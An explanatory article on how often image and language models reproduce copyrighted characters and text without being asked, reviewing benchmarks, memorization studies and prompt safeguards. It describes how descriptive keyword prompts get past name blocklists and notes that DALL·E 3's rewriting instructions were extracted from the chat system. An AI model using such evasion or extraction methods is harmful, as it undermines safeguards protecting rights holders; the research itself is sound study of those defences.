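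Other lists are less clear. Ariel's begins with "red hair" and "mermaid", and someone illustrating a children's party invitation might well ask for a red-haired mermaid. Once a green tail, purple seashells and blue eyes are added, the list describes Disney's character. One question on the CopyCat website is whether a request for a "gotham superhero" necessarily means Batman. Gotham is Batman's city, so most people who use the word presumably know the source, but some may want only a dark city and a hero who belongs there.

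These examples illustrate the difference between capability and propensity. Capability is what a model can be made to reproduce, and propensity is what it reproduces when nobody is trying. For unrequested reproduction, propensity is the more important quantity, and one can write it as

$$\text{propensity}=\sum_{x} u(x)\;P(\text{protected character}\mid x)$$

where $u(x)$ is the share of ordinary requests that consist of prompt $x$, and the sum covers prompts whose users did not want a protected character. He and colleagues start with a character, search for words that lead to it, and measure the probability $P$ for those words. They don't measure $u$. A keyword list that works half the time adds almost nothing to propensity if only people looking for the character would write it, while a two-word prompt that thousands of people type could add a lot.

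This limits what the headline result means. He et al. claim only that two generic keywords are "sometimes" enough, and their 40 to 60 percent figures come from longer prompts built around a known target. Searching public collections of real prompts for short anchors, much as Yarkoni et al. searched for product phrases, would give a first estimate of $u$, but someone would still have to decide which of those users wanted the character.

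### Fourteen image models in March 2026

The models in the first CopyCat experiments date from 2024 or earlier. In March 2026, researchers at Sony tested a broader set, described in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026). Their benchmark covers 201 entities: 46 celebrities, 43 comic, cartoon and manga characters, 39 company logos, 38 superheroes and villains, and 35 video game characters. It includes trademarks and people's likenesses as well as copyrighted characters.

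Sony has an interest in the results because it owns characters of this kind. *How to Evaluate and Mitigate IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI?*, an earlier Sony AI paper by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), lists Sony, Marvel and Nintendo as holders of rights to characters that generators reproduce. Hoag and colleagues state that their benchmark does not assess legal risk. They publish their method in enough detail for others to check the main weaknesses.

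Each entity has nine prompts. Three are direct prompts, which contain its name, and two of those add a description. The other six are indirect: two lists of up to 50 keywords, two descriptions of about 30 words and two of about 60. The language model Llama 3.1-8B wrote the keywords and descriptions, and a program rejected any that contained the name or a known alias. There were 1,809 prompts in total, and each generator produced two images per prompt unless it refused.

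A second model then checked the images for any recognizable character, celebrity or logo. On average, it found one for about 50 percent of direct prompts and 27 to 28 percent of indirect prompts, whether those used short descriptions, long descriptions or keywords. Refused prompts count as having no recognizable entity, so a strict refusal policy lowers a model's rate.

| Model | Refused, all prompts | Recognizable entity, all prompts | Recognizable entity, keywords without the name | Recognizable entity, prompts with the name (estimate) |
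|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 5% | 49% | 39% | 70% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 11% | 45% | 39% | 60% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0% | 44% | 35% | 65% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16% | 40% | 33% | 55% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 6% | 44% | 32% | 65% |
| Stable Image Core | 1% | 42% | 31% | 70% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1% | 41% | 28% | 70% |
| PixArt-Sigma | 0% | 35% | 27% | 50% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0% | 34% | 26% | 45% |
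| Stable Image Ultra | 1% | 38% | 26% | 60% |
| Gen-4 Image (Runway) | 31% | 19% | 20% | 15% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 11% | 18% | 19% | 20% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 37% | 14% | 15% | 15% |
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 50% | 17% | 15% | 20% |

The keyword column averages the five categories in proportion to their size. The last column comes from a short calculation. A third of the prompts contain the name, so

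$$r_{\text{all}}=\tfrac{1}{3}\,r_{\text{named}}+\tfrac{2}{3}\,r_{\text{unnamed}}$$

Solving this for $r_{\text{named}}$ gives a rough value for each model, rounded here to the nearest five percent. The values for the two Amazon models and Gen-4 Image agree with the 15 to 20 percent that Hoag and colleagues report.

On ten of the models, a name was roughly twice as likely as a list of keywords to produce something recognizable. On the four models at the bottom of the table, the name gave little or no advantage. Three of them refused about 80 percent of direct prompts. The fourth, DALL·E 3, refused far less often, but its service rewrites prompts before generating an image, which may have a similar effect. Refusals also make a model's overall rate lower than its rate on the prompts it accepts. Titan Image G2 refused half of all prompts and produced a recognizable entity for 17 percent of all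 prompts, or about a third of those it accepted.

Results varied more by category than by type of indirect prompt. Keywords led to a recognizable entity in 47 percent of cases for superheroes and villains, 34 percent for logos, 28 percent for video game characters, 27 percent for comic and cartoon characters, and 7 percent for celebrities. Faces are harder to describe than costumes. The description of the actor Daniel Craig, for example, includes a lean build, short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw, which would fit many men. Hoag and colleagues consider such generic wording one possible reason for the low celebrity rate. They add that developers may have removed celebrities from training data or altered faces in outputs.

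Hoag and colleagues describe the benchmark's indirect prompts inconsistently, first as a model of everyday use by people who don't want protected content, and later as simulated attempts to get around safeguards. The second account fits many of the prompts better. Wonder Woman's keywords include a golden lasso, a tiara and Amazonian armor. The description for Apple asks for a commercial logo with a bitten fruit and adds that the company is based in California, so a model that returns Apple's logo has done what the prompt asked. The average of 27 to 28 percent therefore shows how often a detailed description is enough to produce protected content, and the rate for ordinary prompts without names is probably much lower.

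### How far to trust the automatic judge

Hoag and colleagues tested 14 image-reading models as judges on 14,809 images that people had labeled for whether they contained the intended entity. About 60 percent of the images came from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and the rest from the web. They chose Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which performed best. It was right on 67.7 percent of the images, and its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases it found with the share of its detections that were correct, was 71.3 percent. The accuracy is unimpressive, since answering "no" every time would have been right on 53.5 percent of the images.

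Together, the two scores imply that the judge found the entity in about 86 percent of the images that contained it, but also wrongly reported it in about 48 percent of the images that didn't. At that false positive rate, at least 48 percent of the generated images in the benchmark would have counted as recognizable. The actual share for indirect prompts was far lower, so the judge's false positive rate there must have been lower too.

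The validation images were probably harder to judge. Many of the negative examples came from prompts or web searches for a famous name, and some may show a close relative of the intended character. People marked whether each image showed the intended entity and whether it contained several entities, but only the first mark determined the label. The judge, however, looked for any protected entity. If a search for Batman returned a picture of Superman, the label would be negative and the judge's correct "yes" would count as an error. The published accuracy therefore understates the judge's ability by an unknown amount, and nobody can use it to correct the benchmark's rates. Hoag and colleagues had no human labels for the benchmark images.

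Looking for any entity is useful for studying unrequested reproduction, because a user who gets Superman from a description of an obscure hero has still received a protected character. But the resulting figures are not directly comparable with DETECT, which counts only the character the prompt was built around.

The rate was 1.7 times as high for the more popular entities as for the less popular ones, which fits the idea that models learn characters that appear often in their training data. But the judge also affects this comparison, because it can't report an obscure character it doesn't recognize. The "less mainstream" entities were not very obscure either, since Llama 3.1-8B was able to list them.

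### Video generators

Fewer rates have been published for video. With names as prompts, He and colleagues detected about 28 of their 50 characters in videos from VideoFusion, judging by the first, middle and last of 16 frames. Keywords from LAION captions were again the most effective, though the gap between them and full descriptions was smaller than for images. Some videos also contained watermarks. Haviv and colleagues regard a watermark as a functional feature that copyright does not protect, so reproducing one would be a different kind of memorization from reproducing a character.

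Many video systems first generate a picture and then animate it. Researchers He and colleagues expect their findings on image generators to apply to these systems, since a character in the first picture would presumably stay in the video. Wang and colleagues report that both image and video models can produce protected characters from descriptive details alone. The models they discuss include Stable Video Diffusion and OpenAI's Sora. According to Hoag and colleagues, that study covered six characters and had people judge the results.

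Hoag and colleagues tested no video models, and *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) still calls the video setting relatively underexplored. It mainly covers users who supply a protected picture and ask a system to animate it. Because those users provide the character themselves, such tests would not show how often a generic prompt produces a copyrighted character.

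## Verbatim passages in answers to ordinary text requests

Copying is easier to count in text than in pictures because a program can search a collection of documents for a string of words without judging likeness. But most counts come from extraction studies, whose prompts usually contain part of the text the researchers want back. These studies measure a model's capability to reproduce text rather than its propensity to do so, which is how often someone else's sentences appear when a user asks for something like a cover letter or a bedtime story.

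### What extraction leaves open

Language models can reproduce very long works. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) presents a text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* generated with Llama 3.1 70B, a downloadable model from Meta. The text is a 99.2 percent match for the published book, and most of the differences are in formatting or in British and American usage. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and two co-authors reported that people can also extract books from production models, which companies offer to the public.

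A model can also contain text that hardly anyone could extract from it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token passages from *The Da Vinci Code* and calculated how likely it was to continue with the novel's next 50 tokens. They counted a continuation as memorized if it was more probable than every passage in a book by the same author published after the model's training data ends. By this test, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of the novel.

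However, the threshold for this novel was a probability of only about $10^{-21}$. If one try produces a passage with probability $p$, the chance of getting it at least once in $n$ tries is

$$P(\text{at least once})=1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p=10^{-21}$, a 95 percent chance of extracting the passage requires about $3\times10^{21}$ tries. At a thousand tries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 tries per passage, the share of the novel that someone could extract word for word falls to 12.3 percent.

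Even that share depends on prompts copied from the novel. A request for a thriller about a murder in a museum contains none of the novel's sentences, and the model may then be far less likely to generate them.

### Ordinary requests to chatbots

OpenAI has said that "regurgitation", its word for such copying, is rare when nobody is trying to cause it. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, tested this on 11 chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They wrote or collected 3,696 prompts for 15 realistic tasks, which included creative writing (such as short stories and satire), explanations (such as tutorials and encyclopedia articles) and arguments (such as essays and film reviews). One prompt asked for a travel blog post about Rwanda. The models all date from 2024 and are now several generations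 old.

None of the companies had disclosed its training data, so Aerni and colleagues searched 10 terabytes of public web text from before the spring of 2022. The search misses newer pages and private sources. They looked for stretches of at least 50 characters that occurred identically on the web, discounted anything the prompt already contained, and calculated

$$\text{overlap rate}=\frac{\text{characters inside a match of 50 or more characters}}{\text{all characters in the answer}}$$

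For instance, a 2,000-character answer with matches of 60, 70 and 90 characters has an overlap rate of 11 percent. The average rate ranged from about 7 percent for Google's Gemini models to just over 15 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Rates were similar in about 73,000 real conversations from two public collections, though those involved even older models.

Explanatory writing had at least three times the overlap of creative writing, and encyclopedia articles had the most, at over 27 percent. Half of the stories that models wrote for prompts from a Reddit writing forum contained no 50-character match.

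Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, and many of the matches were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which nobody owns. Other matches were distinctive, including a fragment about the frequency of microwaves that occurs on only a few web pages.

People use stock phrases too, so Aerni and colleagues ran the same search on stories, explanations and film reviews by human writers, all posted after the models' training data ends. At least half of the human texts in each group had no match, while the models' median overlap rate was as high as 7.5 percent. The human film reviews, however, had an average overlap of over 7 percent, mostly because of plagiarism. The researchers checked 135 reviews that consisted almost entirely of existing text and found that 122 were copies of older reviews.

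Another comparison gives better evidence of memorization. The researchers asked the models for news articles about real events, some from before the training cutoff and some from after it. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Journalistic clichés should be about equally common in both groups, so they can't easily explain the difference.

Long matches were rare. About 2.5 percent of answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server. Wikipedia lets anyone reuse its text with attribution, but a user who doesn't know that a passage comes from Wikipedia can't credit it. A few answers consisted almost entirely of existing text, pieced together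 from several sources.

Aerni and colleagues tested whether asking for originality reduces copying. They used a system prompt, a set of instructions that a service places before the user's request, to discourage models from reproducing existing text. The average overlap rate fell from about 16 to 6 percent for the Llama models and by at least 3 percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. But some answers still contained copied stretches of 600 to 700 characters, so asking for originality reduces borrowed phrases more reliably than it prevents rare long copies.

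### Ruling out coincidence

A match with existing text doesn't prove memorization, because any fluent writer will sometimes produce a sentence that somebody has already written. Cooper and colleagues estimate how often this happens by running the same test on training text and on similar text from outside the training data. A model can't have memorized the outside text, so its matches there show how many to expect from predictability alone.

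They tried this on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries of 2021 to 2023, which were in the data, and 5,000 from entries of 2024, which were too recent. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and continued it, always choosing the most probable next token. They calculated the false-positive level as

$$\alpha=\frac{1+m}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the number of outside passages and $m$ is the number that the model continued exactly. The added ones count the passage under test as if it, too, came from outside the training data.

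When the continuation was 10 tokens long, the model got 7.54 percent of the training passages exactly right. The false-positive rate, measured on passages from outside the training data, was 1.84 percent, so coincidence could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. For 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent. The 0.04 percent comes from a single outside passage, which turned out to have been in the training data in some form.

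That passage shows how hard it is to be sure that a comparison text is new. In the test on novels, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a later book in the same series. The later book repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model presumably learned elsewhere, so they had to remove such quotations before using the book as a baseline.

According to Cooper, researchers commonly require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, to call it memorization. Aerni and colleagues used a threshold of 50 characters, which is only 12 to 17 tokens, so their average overlap rates must include many coincidences. Coincidences could well make up more than a quarter of the overlap, because a match with any web page counted, while OLMo 2 had to produce one particular continuation. Aerni and colleagues' figures for matches of 100 or 1,000 characters are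 much better evidence of memorization.

The length of a match alone doesn't determine whether it infringes copyright. A passage of fewer than 37 words may be a large part of a song lyric, the kind of text at issue in GEMA's case against OpenAI.

### Three models and their complete training data

A direct measurement requires a model whose training data is public and searchable. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) used three such models. Comma, which has 7 billion parameters, was trained on Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is a version of Comma trained further, with two-thirds of that further training on Dynaword, a Danish collection. OLMo 3 32B was trained on Dolma 3, a collection of about 6 trillion tokens, mostly from the web.

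Their method, PropMe, compares how much training text a model reproduces under five conditions:

- no prompt, only the marker that opens a document
- one very common word, such as "The"
- an everyday sentence from Tatoeba, a collection that volunteers write
- a sentence close in subject and style to the training data but from a source outside it, such as a new Wikipedia article
- the first 50 tokens of a training document

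The training-document condition is a standard extraction test and measures capability, while the other four conditions measure propensity. To keep the two separate, Barmina and colleagues discarded every sentence that appeared word for word in the training data. For OLMo 3, this removed 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences, which suggests how much ordinary language such a dataset contains.

The researchers generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens for each condition and each combination of model and collection, 200,000 in all. The program SimpleTrace then searched the entire collection for text matching each output. It uses an index that lists every position in the collection in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so it can find a phrase among trillions of tokens much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. For each position in an output, it returns the longest stretch that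 occurs in the training data.

To compare propensity with capability, Barmina and colleagues define a score:

$$\mathrm{PM}=\frac{p}{p+c}$$

Here $p$ is the amount of copying in one of the propensity conditions, and $c$ is the amount after the opening of a training document. A score of 0.5 means that the two are equal. One of their measures of copying is near-verbatim recall, roughly the share of an output's words that also appear, in long and nearly identical blocks, in a matching training document. For OLMo 3 it was 0.025 without a prompt and 0.009 after a training document's opening:

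$$\mathrm{PM}=\frac{0.025}{0.025+0.009}\approx0.74$$

OLMo 3 therefore copied more with no prompt than in the extraction test. For everyday sentences and sentences close to the training data, the three models had PM scores between 0.02 and 0.20. Because PM is a ratio, it doesn't show how much a model copied. Values of 0.002 and 0.004 give a PM of 0.33, and so do 0.02 and 0.04, which represent ten times as much copying. The absolute rates in the table are more informative. They are the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, not counting repetitions of a single phrase.

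| Model and collection searched | No prompt | One common word | Everyday sentence | Sentence close to the training data | Opening of a training document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

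Fewer than one in 100 outputs prompted with an everyday sentence contained a long copied passage. With ten outputs per sentence, 3 to 7 percent of the sentences produced at least one such passage. DFM Decoder's figure is low, at 1.9 percent, because without a prompt it mostly writes Danish, and Common Pile is in English.

The 41.4 percent for OLMo 3 is high largely because the model mostly wrote code when it had no prompt. Among its outputs in ordinary language, the share was 8.7 percent. Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 matching outputs per model and condition after Claude Opus 5.5 had sorted them into categories. The long matches without a prompt were mostly licenses, code and templates. DFM Decoder also produced formulaic notices of sales and auctions from old Danish newspapers. Everyday sentences used as prompts led to Bible passages and reading-comprehension exercises, and an academic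 sentence could lead to an open-access license notice.

Few copyright owners would object to any of this, and people are supposed to copy license notices. Most of these passages also occurred many times in the training data, which is consistent with the studies of duplicated pictures. But repetition doesn't explain all of them. Without a prompt, 6.6 percent of Comma's outputs contained a long passage whose first 50 tokens occurred only once in Common Pile, compared with 5.1 percent in the extraction test.

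The results also show that ordinary extraction tests can miss copying, because they usually check only whether the model continues a document correctly. The models did so in 1 to 2 percent of outputs, but 9 to 14 percent contained a long passage from somewhere in the training data. Most of the copied text came from documents the researchers were not trying to extract. Together with the results for empty prompts, this means that a low extraction rate does not guarantee less copying in other uses.

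All three are base models, which have learned only to continue text. Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by training it further on instructions and on people's ratings of its answers. Barmina and colleagues warn that this training could increase or reduce copying. The empty prompt has no real counterpart in a chat service, where a user always asks for something. The researchers also did not test actual requests, such as one that mentions a book's topic or title without quoting it.

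The results are nevertheless roughly in line with those for chatbots. Only about 2.5 percent of the chatbot answers contained a match of 100 characters, so the share with a 50-token match, which is about 150 to 200 characters long, must have been lower. For base models given everyday sentences or sentences close to the training data, that share was between 0.4 and 2.8 percent. The agreement may be partly luck, because the models, prompts and output lengths differed. The evidence so far suggests that long copied passages are uncommon in ordinary use, but that a service with millions of users would still produce many of them.

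### Borrowed plots and characters

A story that retells a novel in new sentences can also infringe copyright, but a search for identical words can't find it. In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) developed what they believed was the first automatic test for this kind of copying by language models.

They collected study-guide summaries of 118 copyrighted works of fiction and had GPT-4 list about 20 main events from each. They then gave a model the beginning of a story based on one event and asked it to write an original story from there. One version of this prompt, which *ISACL* (2025) reprints, asks for a story distinct from any existing copyrighted novel. A program then checked which of the book's other events and characters appeared in the story. A story counted as copying events if it passed a threshold of five events, and as copying characters if it passed a threshold of three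 names, not counting those in the prompt.

The table compares the results with a test of literal copying, in which the model received 200 words of a novel and had to reproduce the next 50 almost exactly.

| Model | Literal copying | Copied events | Copied characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
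| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

Llama 3 70B Instruct is the chat version of the base model above it in the table. Its further training nearly eliminated literal copying but cut character copying only to about a quarter of the base model's level, which is another reason not to apply results for base models to chatbots. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, literal copying fell while the copying of events and characters rose, so a low rate of verbatim copying doesn't mean that a model's stories are original.

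Asking for originality reduced copied characters less than it reduced borrowed phrases. When Chen and colleagues added a reminder not to copy existing works, the share of Llama 3 70B's stories with copied characters fell from 15.6 to 15.0 percent. They suspect that models never learn to tell whether their output comes from protected material. Blocking exact matches had no meaningful effect on copied characters either.

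These percentages are hard to translate into a rate for ordinary requests. Each prompt contained an event from the novel, so it supplied part of the plot, just as a long keyword list supplies part of Mario's costume. Human reviewers found that about a third of the event checker's reported events were not in the story. A first name alone could count as a character, so some matches could be coincidences, and Chen and colleagues did not run the test on novels from outside the training data. But the count would have missed characters that were copied under a new name.

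When writing stories, some newer models seem to reuse stock material that belongs to no one, whereas image generators fall back on copyrighted characters such as Mario. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) describes 20,000 stories from four current models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. At least one of 11 words, including character names, places and professions, appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories, and more than half featured a lighthouse. The paper speculates that developers trained the models to avoid copyrighted characters, but leaves the question to later research.

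## Why filters on the words of a prompt miss characters

A service can try to keep a protected character out of a picture by checking or changing the user's prompt before generating the picture. Some services refuse prompts that contain certain names. Others judge what the whole prompt means, have a language model rewrite it, or add a negative prompt. These safeguards all depend on finding the character in the prompt, but a generic prompt contains little that identifies the character.

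### Lists of blocked names

The simplest keyword filter searches a prompt for each name on a list and refuses the request if it finds one. DALL·E 3 has such a filter. In tests by He and colleagues, it blocked prompts that named characters but not every prompt that described them.

Hoag and colleagues published refusal rates for newer services. The table shows the three strictest of their 14 models, along with FLUX.1-dev, which anyone can download and which refused nothing. The figures for keyword prompts are averages of the published category rates, weighted by category size.

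| Model | Refused, name in the prompt | Refused, keywords without the name | Recognizable entity, among accepted keyword prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | About 80% | 36% | 24% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | About 80% | 13% | 17% |
| Gen-4 Image (Runway) | About 80% | 10% | 22% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0% | 0% | 26% |

The keyword prompts that Titan Image G2 and Gen-4 Image accepted produced recognizable characters almost as often as those given to a model with no filter. The models also differ in training, so isolating the filters' effect would require testing the same model with its filter on and off. On average, the 14 models refused 7 to 8 percent of prompts without a name.

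These rates may overstate how well the services handle descriptions. The prompts often included hints such as a franchise or occupation, and a language model had written them. Hoag and colleagues think this may have triggered more refusals. The services also report only that content moderation stopped a request, so a refusal may have come from a check on the finished image rather than on the words of the prompt.

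Name lists also cover only what the developer chose to block. The three strict models refused nearly every prompt that named a character or celebrity but only 1 to 2 percent of logo prompts. Google's Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 refused superhero prompts more than three times as often as prompts in any other category.

The opposite error is refusing a harmless request because it contains a listed name. The 50 characters that He and colleagues studied include Link, Woody, Thor and Snow White. A filter that blocked these words would also block requests for a chain link fence, a woody hillside, the Norse god and the fairy tale. A developer can reduce such errors by requiring a second word, such as the title of the game or film, but the filter then misses requests that give only the character's name.

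Adding anchors to the list would make this problem much worse. "Plumber" is an ordinary word, and if one in 20 prompts containing it produced Mario, blocking the word would stop 19 harmless requests for every copy prevented. Blocking combinations of words is more precise, but there are too many of them. The 50 candidate keywords that He and colleagues collected for each character form 1,225 pairs and about 2.1 million sets of five. Many of those sets would describe an original character just as well.

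A generator can use any caption word as a cue and combine weak cues into a strong one. A blocklist checks for each entry separately, so it misses generic prompts, in which no single word is objectionable.

### Classifiers that judge the whole prompt

A classifier can take the combination of words into account. He et al. built two to test whether a service could recognize prompts that pointed to a popular character. One asked a language model whether the description resembled any copyrighted character. The other converted the prompt into a vector, compared it with a database of character descriptions, and flagged the prompt if its cosine similarity to any of them exceeded 0.7.

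In a test on 200 character descriptions and 200 ordinary prompts, the language model caught 93.7 percent of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3 percent of the ordinary prompts. The database method caught 91.3 percent and wrongly flagged 4.4 percent.

Most requests to a real service are harmless, so even a false-alarm rate of 3.3 percent can produce many more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose that one request in 1,000 would produce a protected character. Out of 100,000 requests, the language model would catch about 94 of the 100 risky ones and flag about 3,300 harmless ones, or about 35 false alarms for every correct flag. Its flags would be a poor basis for refusing requests, though they might be acceptable if the service only adjusted the flagged prompts.

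The test also left out the hardest cases, such as "videogame, plumber." That prompt falls between the descriptions of particular characters and the ordinary prompts, which the researchers chose because they were unlikely to raise copyright problems. Whether it produces Mario depends on the generator as well as the words, so a language model given only the text can at best estimate what the generator will produce.

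A newer system, *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), checks prompts using the image generator's own text encoder. A team at Alibaba built it as a set of safeguards for five downloadable image models. InGuard averages the vectors that the encoder produces for the prompt and passes the result to a small neural network, which scores it for pornography, gore and protected characters. The same vectors steer the image, so if the encoder places a harmless-looking phrase near a character's name, the classifier may detect it.

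The system protects only five characters: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob SquarePants. The researchers built a test of 10,000 prompts, most of which began as a language model's descriptions of real pictures from the internet. To get enough character prompts, they had a language model insert characters into harmless ones. Prompts that named one of the five should trigger the safeguard. The test also included three kinds of prompt that should not:

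- lookalikes, which share visual features with a protected character but are meant to be someone else
- associated characters, such as Patrick Star from SpongeBob's series
- other copyrighted characters that are not on the list, such as Luffy from the manga *One Piece*

InGuard's classifier gave the right character label for 98.2 to 98.8 percent of prompts, depending on the image model. Two conventional classifiers, which used separate text encoders, were right for 97.2 and 96.1 percent. InGuard also flagged fewer harmless prompts, 3.8 to 6.6 percent compared with 8.0 and 13.1 percent. These false alarms include harmless prompts flagged for pornography or gore.

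The accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the safeguard handles generic prompts, because the test prompts that should trigger it mention the characters directly. *InGuard* reports no separate error rate for lookalikes. If lookalikes make up a small part of the test, the classifier could get many of them wrong and still score above 98 percent overall.

InGuard is in effect still a blocklist, but it matches meanings instead of spellings. As a policy choice, it counts pictures of unlisted characters, such as Luffy or Patrick Star, as safe, so its published safety rate of 97.9 to 98.8 percent can include images of protected characters.

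The test provides an unusual measurement of unrequested reproduction. Without any safeguard, the five image models produced one of the five characters in only 0.03 to 0.07 percent of images from the 7,501 prompts that didn't ask for them. That is two to five images per model, even though the prompts included lookalikes. The language model that labeled the images was instructed to count only very close likenesses and to treat unclear cases as harmless, so the figure excludes many partial resemblances. It also covers just five characters, and most of the prompts were detailed scene descriptions, which leave less for the generator to fill in than short prompts do.

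### Rewriting the prompt

Prompt rewriting is gentler than refusal because the user still gets a picture. A language model rewrites the request according to instructions, and the image generator receives only the new version. He et al. simulated this with GPT-4 and an adapted copy of DALL·E 3's rewriting instructions, which people had gotten the chat system to reveal. The instructions prohibited naming or describing copyrighted characters. Instead, GPT-4 was to describe a specific different character in about 60 words, changing details such as color and hair.

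The table shows their main results on Playground v2.5. Every original prompt was a character's name. Consistency is the CONS score, which measures only whether the image shows the general kind of thing requested.

| Safeguard | Characters detected, out of 50 | Consistency with the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.33 | 0.75 |
| Prompt rewriting | 14.33 | 0.80 |
| Fullest negative prompt | 20.67 | 0.72 |
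| Both | 4.33 | 0.81 |

Rewriting the prompts cut the number of copyrighted characters generated by about half. Consistency rose slightly, probably because the rewritten prompts had more detail. The consistency score doesn't count the character as part of the request, so it doesn't reflect the disappointment of a user who typed "Mario" and got a different plumber. It is closer to measuring what the user wanted when the prompt is generic.

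Rewritten prompts that failed to keep a character out of the image tended to retain more of the words associated with it. For each rewritten prompt, He and colleagues counted how many it contained of the five keywords that most often accompany the character's name in LAION captions. Rewrites that still produced the character contained 0.667 of these keywords on average, compared with 0.387 for successful ones. In one example, GPT-4 removed Mario's name, which a blocklist would catch, but described his moustache, cap and overalls, including their colors, which are much of the design that copyright protects.

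Those five keywords averaged 0.667 per prompt, so at least a third of the failed rewrites contained none of them, and other words evidently led to the character too. The researchers wrote 100 rewrites for each character and used the generator's encoder to rank them by similarity to the name. The most similar rewrites produced 20 of the 50 characters, and the least similar produced 12. A service could therefore write several versions of a prompt and use the one least similar to the name. This would help, but the generator would still produce many of the characters.

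Rewriting could also introduce anchors the user never typed. A two-word request leaves the character's appearance open, and a language model told to write 60 detailed words has to fill it in. If the model associates "videogame, plumber" with Mario, it may describe his clothes. The main experiment doesn't measure this, because it began with names. Rewriting also changes requests that had no problem. The simulated instructions told GPT-4 to specify the descent and gender of every person, whether or not the user cared.

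InGuard does something similar to the encoded prompt, without changing any words. Its method removes the part of each vector that points toward the character's name. For a prompt vector $p$ and a single name vector $u$, the basic operation is

$$p'=p-\frac{u\cdot p}{\|u\|^2}\,u$$

The result $p'$ has no component along $u$. The full method uses both the English and the Chinese name and applies the change more strongly to words that seem responsible for the match. It made 30 to 68 percent of unsafe images safe, depending on the image model. Those figures combine characters with pornography and gore, so the rate for characters alone may be quite different. Because many images remained unsafe, InGuard also inspects the picture partway through generation.

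### Negative prompts

A negative prompt leaves the user's words alone and takes the place of the blank caption in classifier-free guidance. With $c$ as the encoded prompt and $n$ as the encoded negative prompt, the program uses

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,n)+w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,n)\big]$$

If the user types "Mario" and the service excludes "Mario", then $c$ and $n$ are identical and the bracket is zero. The program then uses its ordinary prediction for "Mario", so the name still influences the output, but without the extra strength that guidance would have given it.

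This probably explains why negative prompts did so little on their own. When He and colleagues excluded the name of the character the user had asked for, the count of characters fell only from 30.33 to 23.67. Also excluding ten keywords, five from the encoder ranking and five from LAION captions, lowered it to 20.67. Rewriting the prompt to remove the name lowered the count to 14.33 without any negative prompt. Adding the name as a negative prompt lowered it further to 7.67, and adding the ten keywords as well lowered it to 4.33. If rewriting and negative prompts had worked independently, that last combination would have left about ten characters.

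Excluding the phrase "copyrighted character" did not change the count for names. Captions seldom say whether the subject of a picture is under copyright, so the generator presumably has not learned to link the phrase to any visual feature. A service therefore has to name the specific characters it wants to exclude.

The most relevant results for unrequested reproduction come from prompts that never contained the character's name. He et al. tested these prompts without rewriting them and used the name as the negative prompt.

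| Prompt without the name | Characters detected, no negative prompt | Characters detected, name excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 60-word description | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| 5 keywords from LAION captions | 19.7 | 12.3 |
| 10 curated keywords | 14.0 | 7.0 |
| 20 curated keywords | 28.0 | 20.7 |
| 50 curated keywords | 29.7 | 16.0 |

The reduction ranged from about a quarter to a half, with almost no loss of consistency. None of these rows comes close to 4.33, which also required rewriting. The cancellation may also occur here. If the encoder maps a set of keywords to nearly the same vector as the name, $c$ and $n$ are again almost equal, and excluding the name removes little. Long lists may also work simply because they describe the costume.

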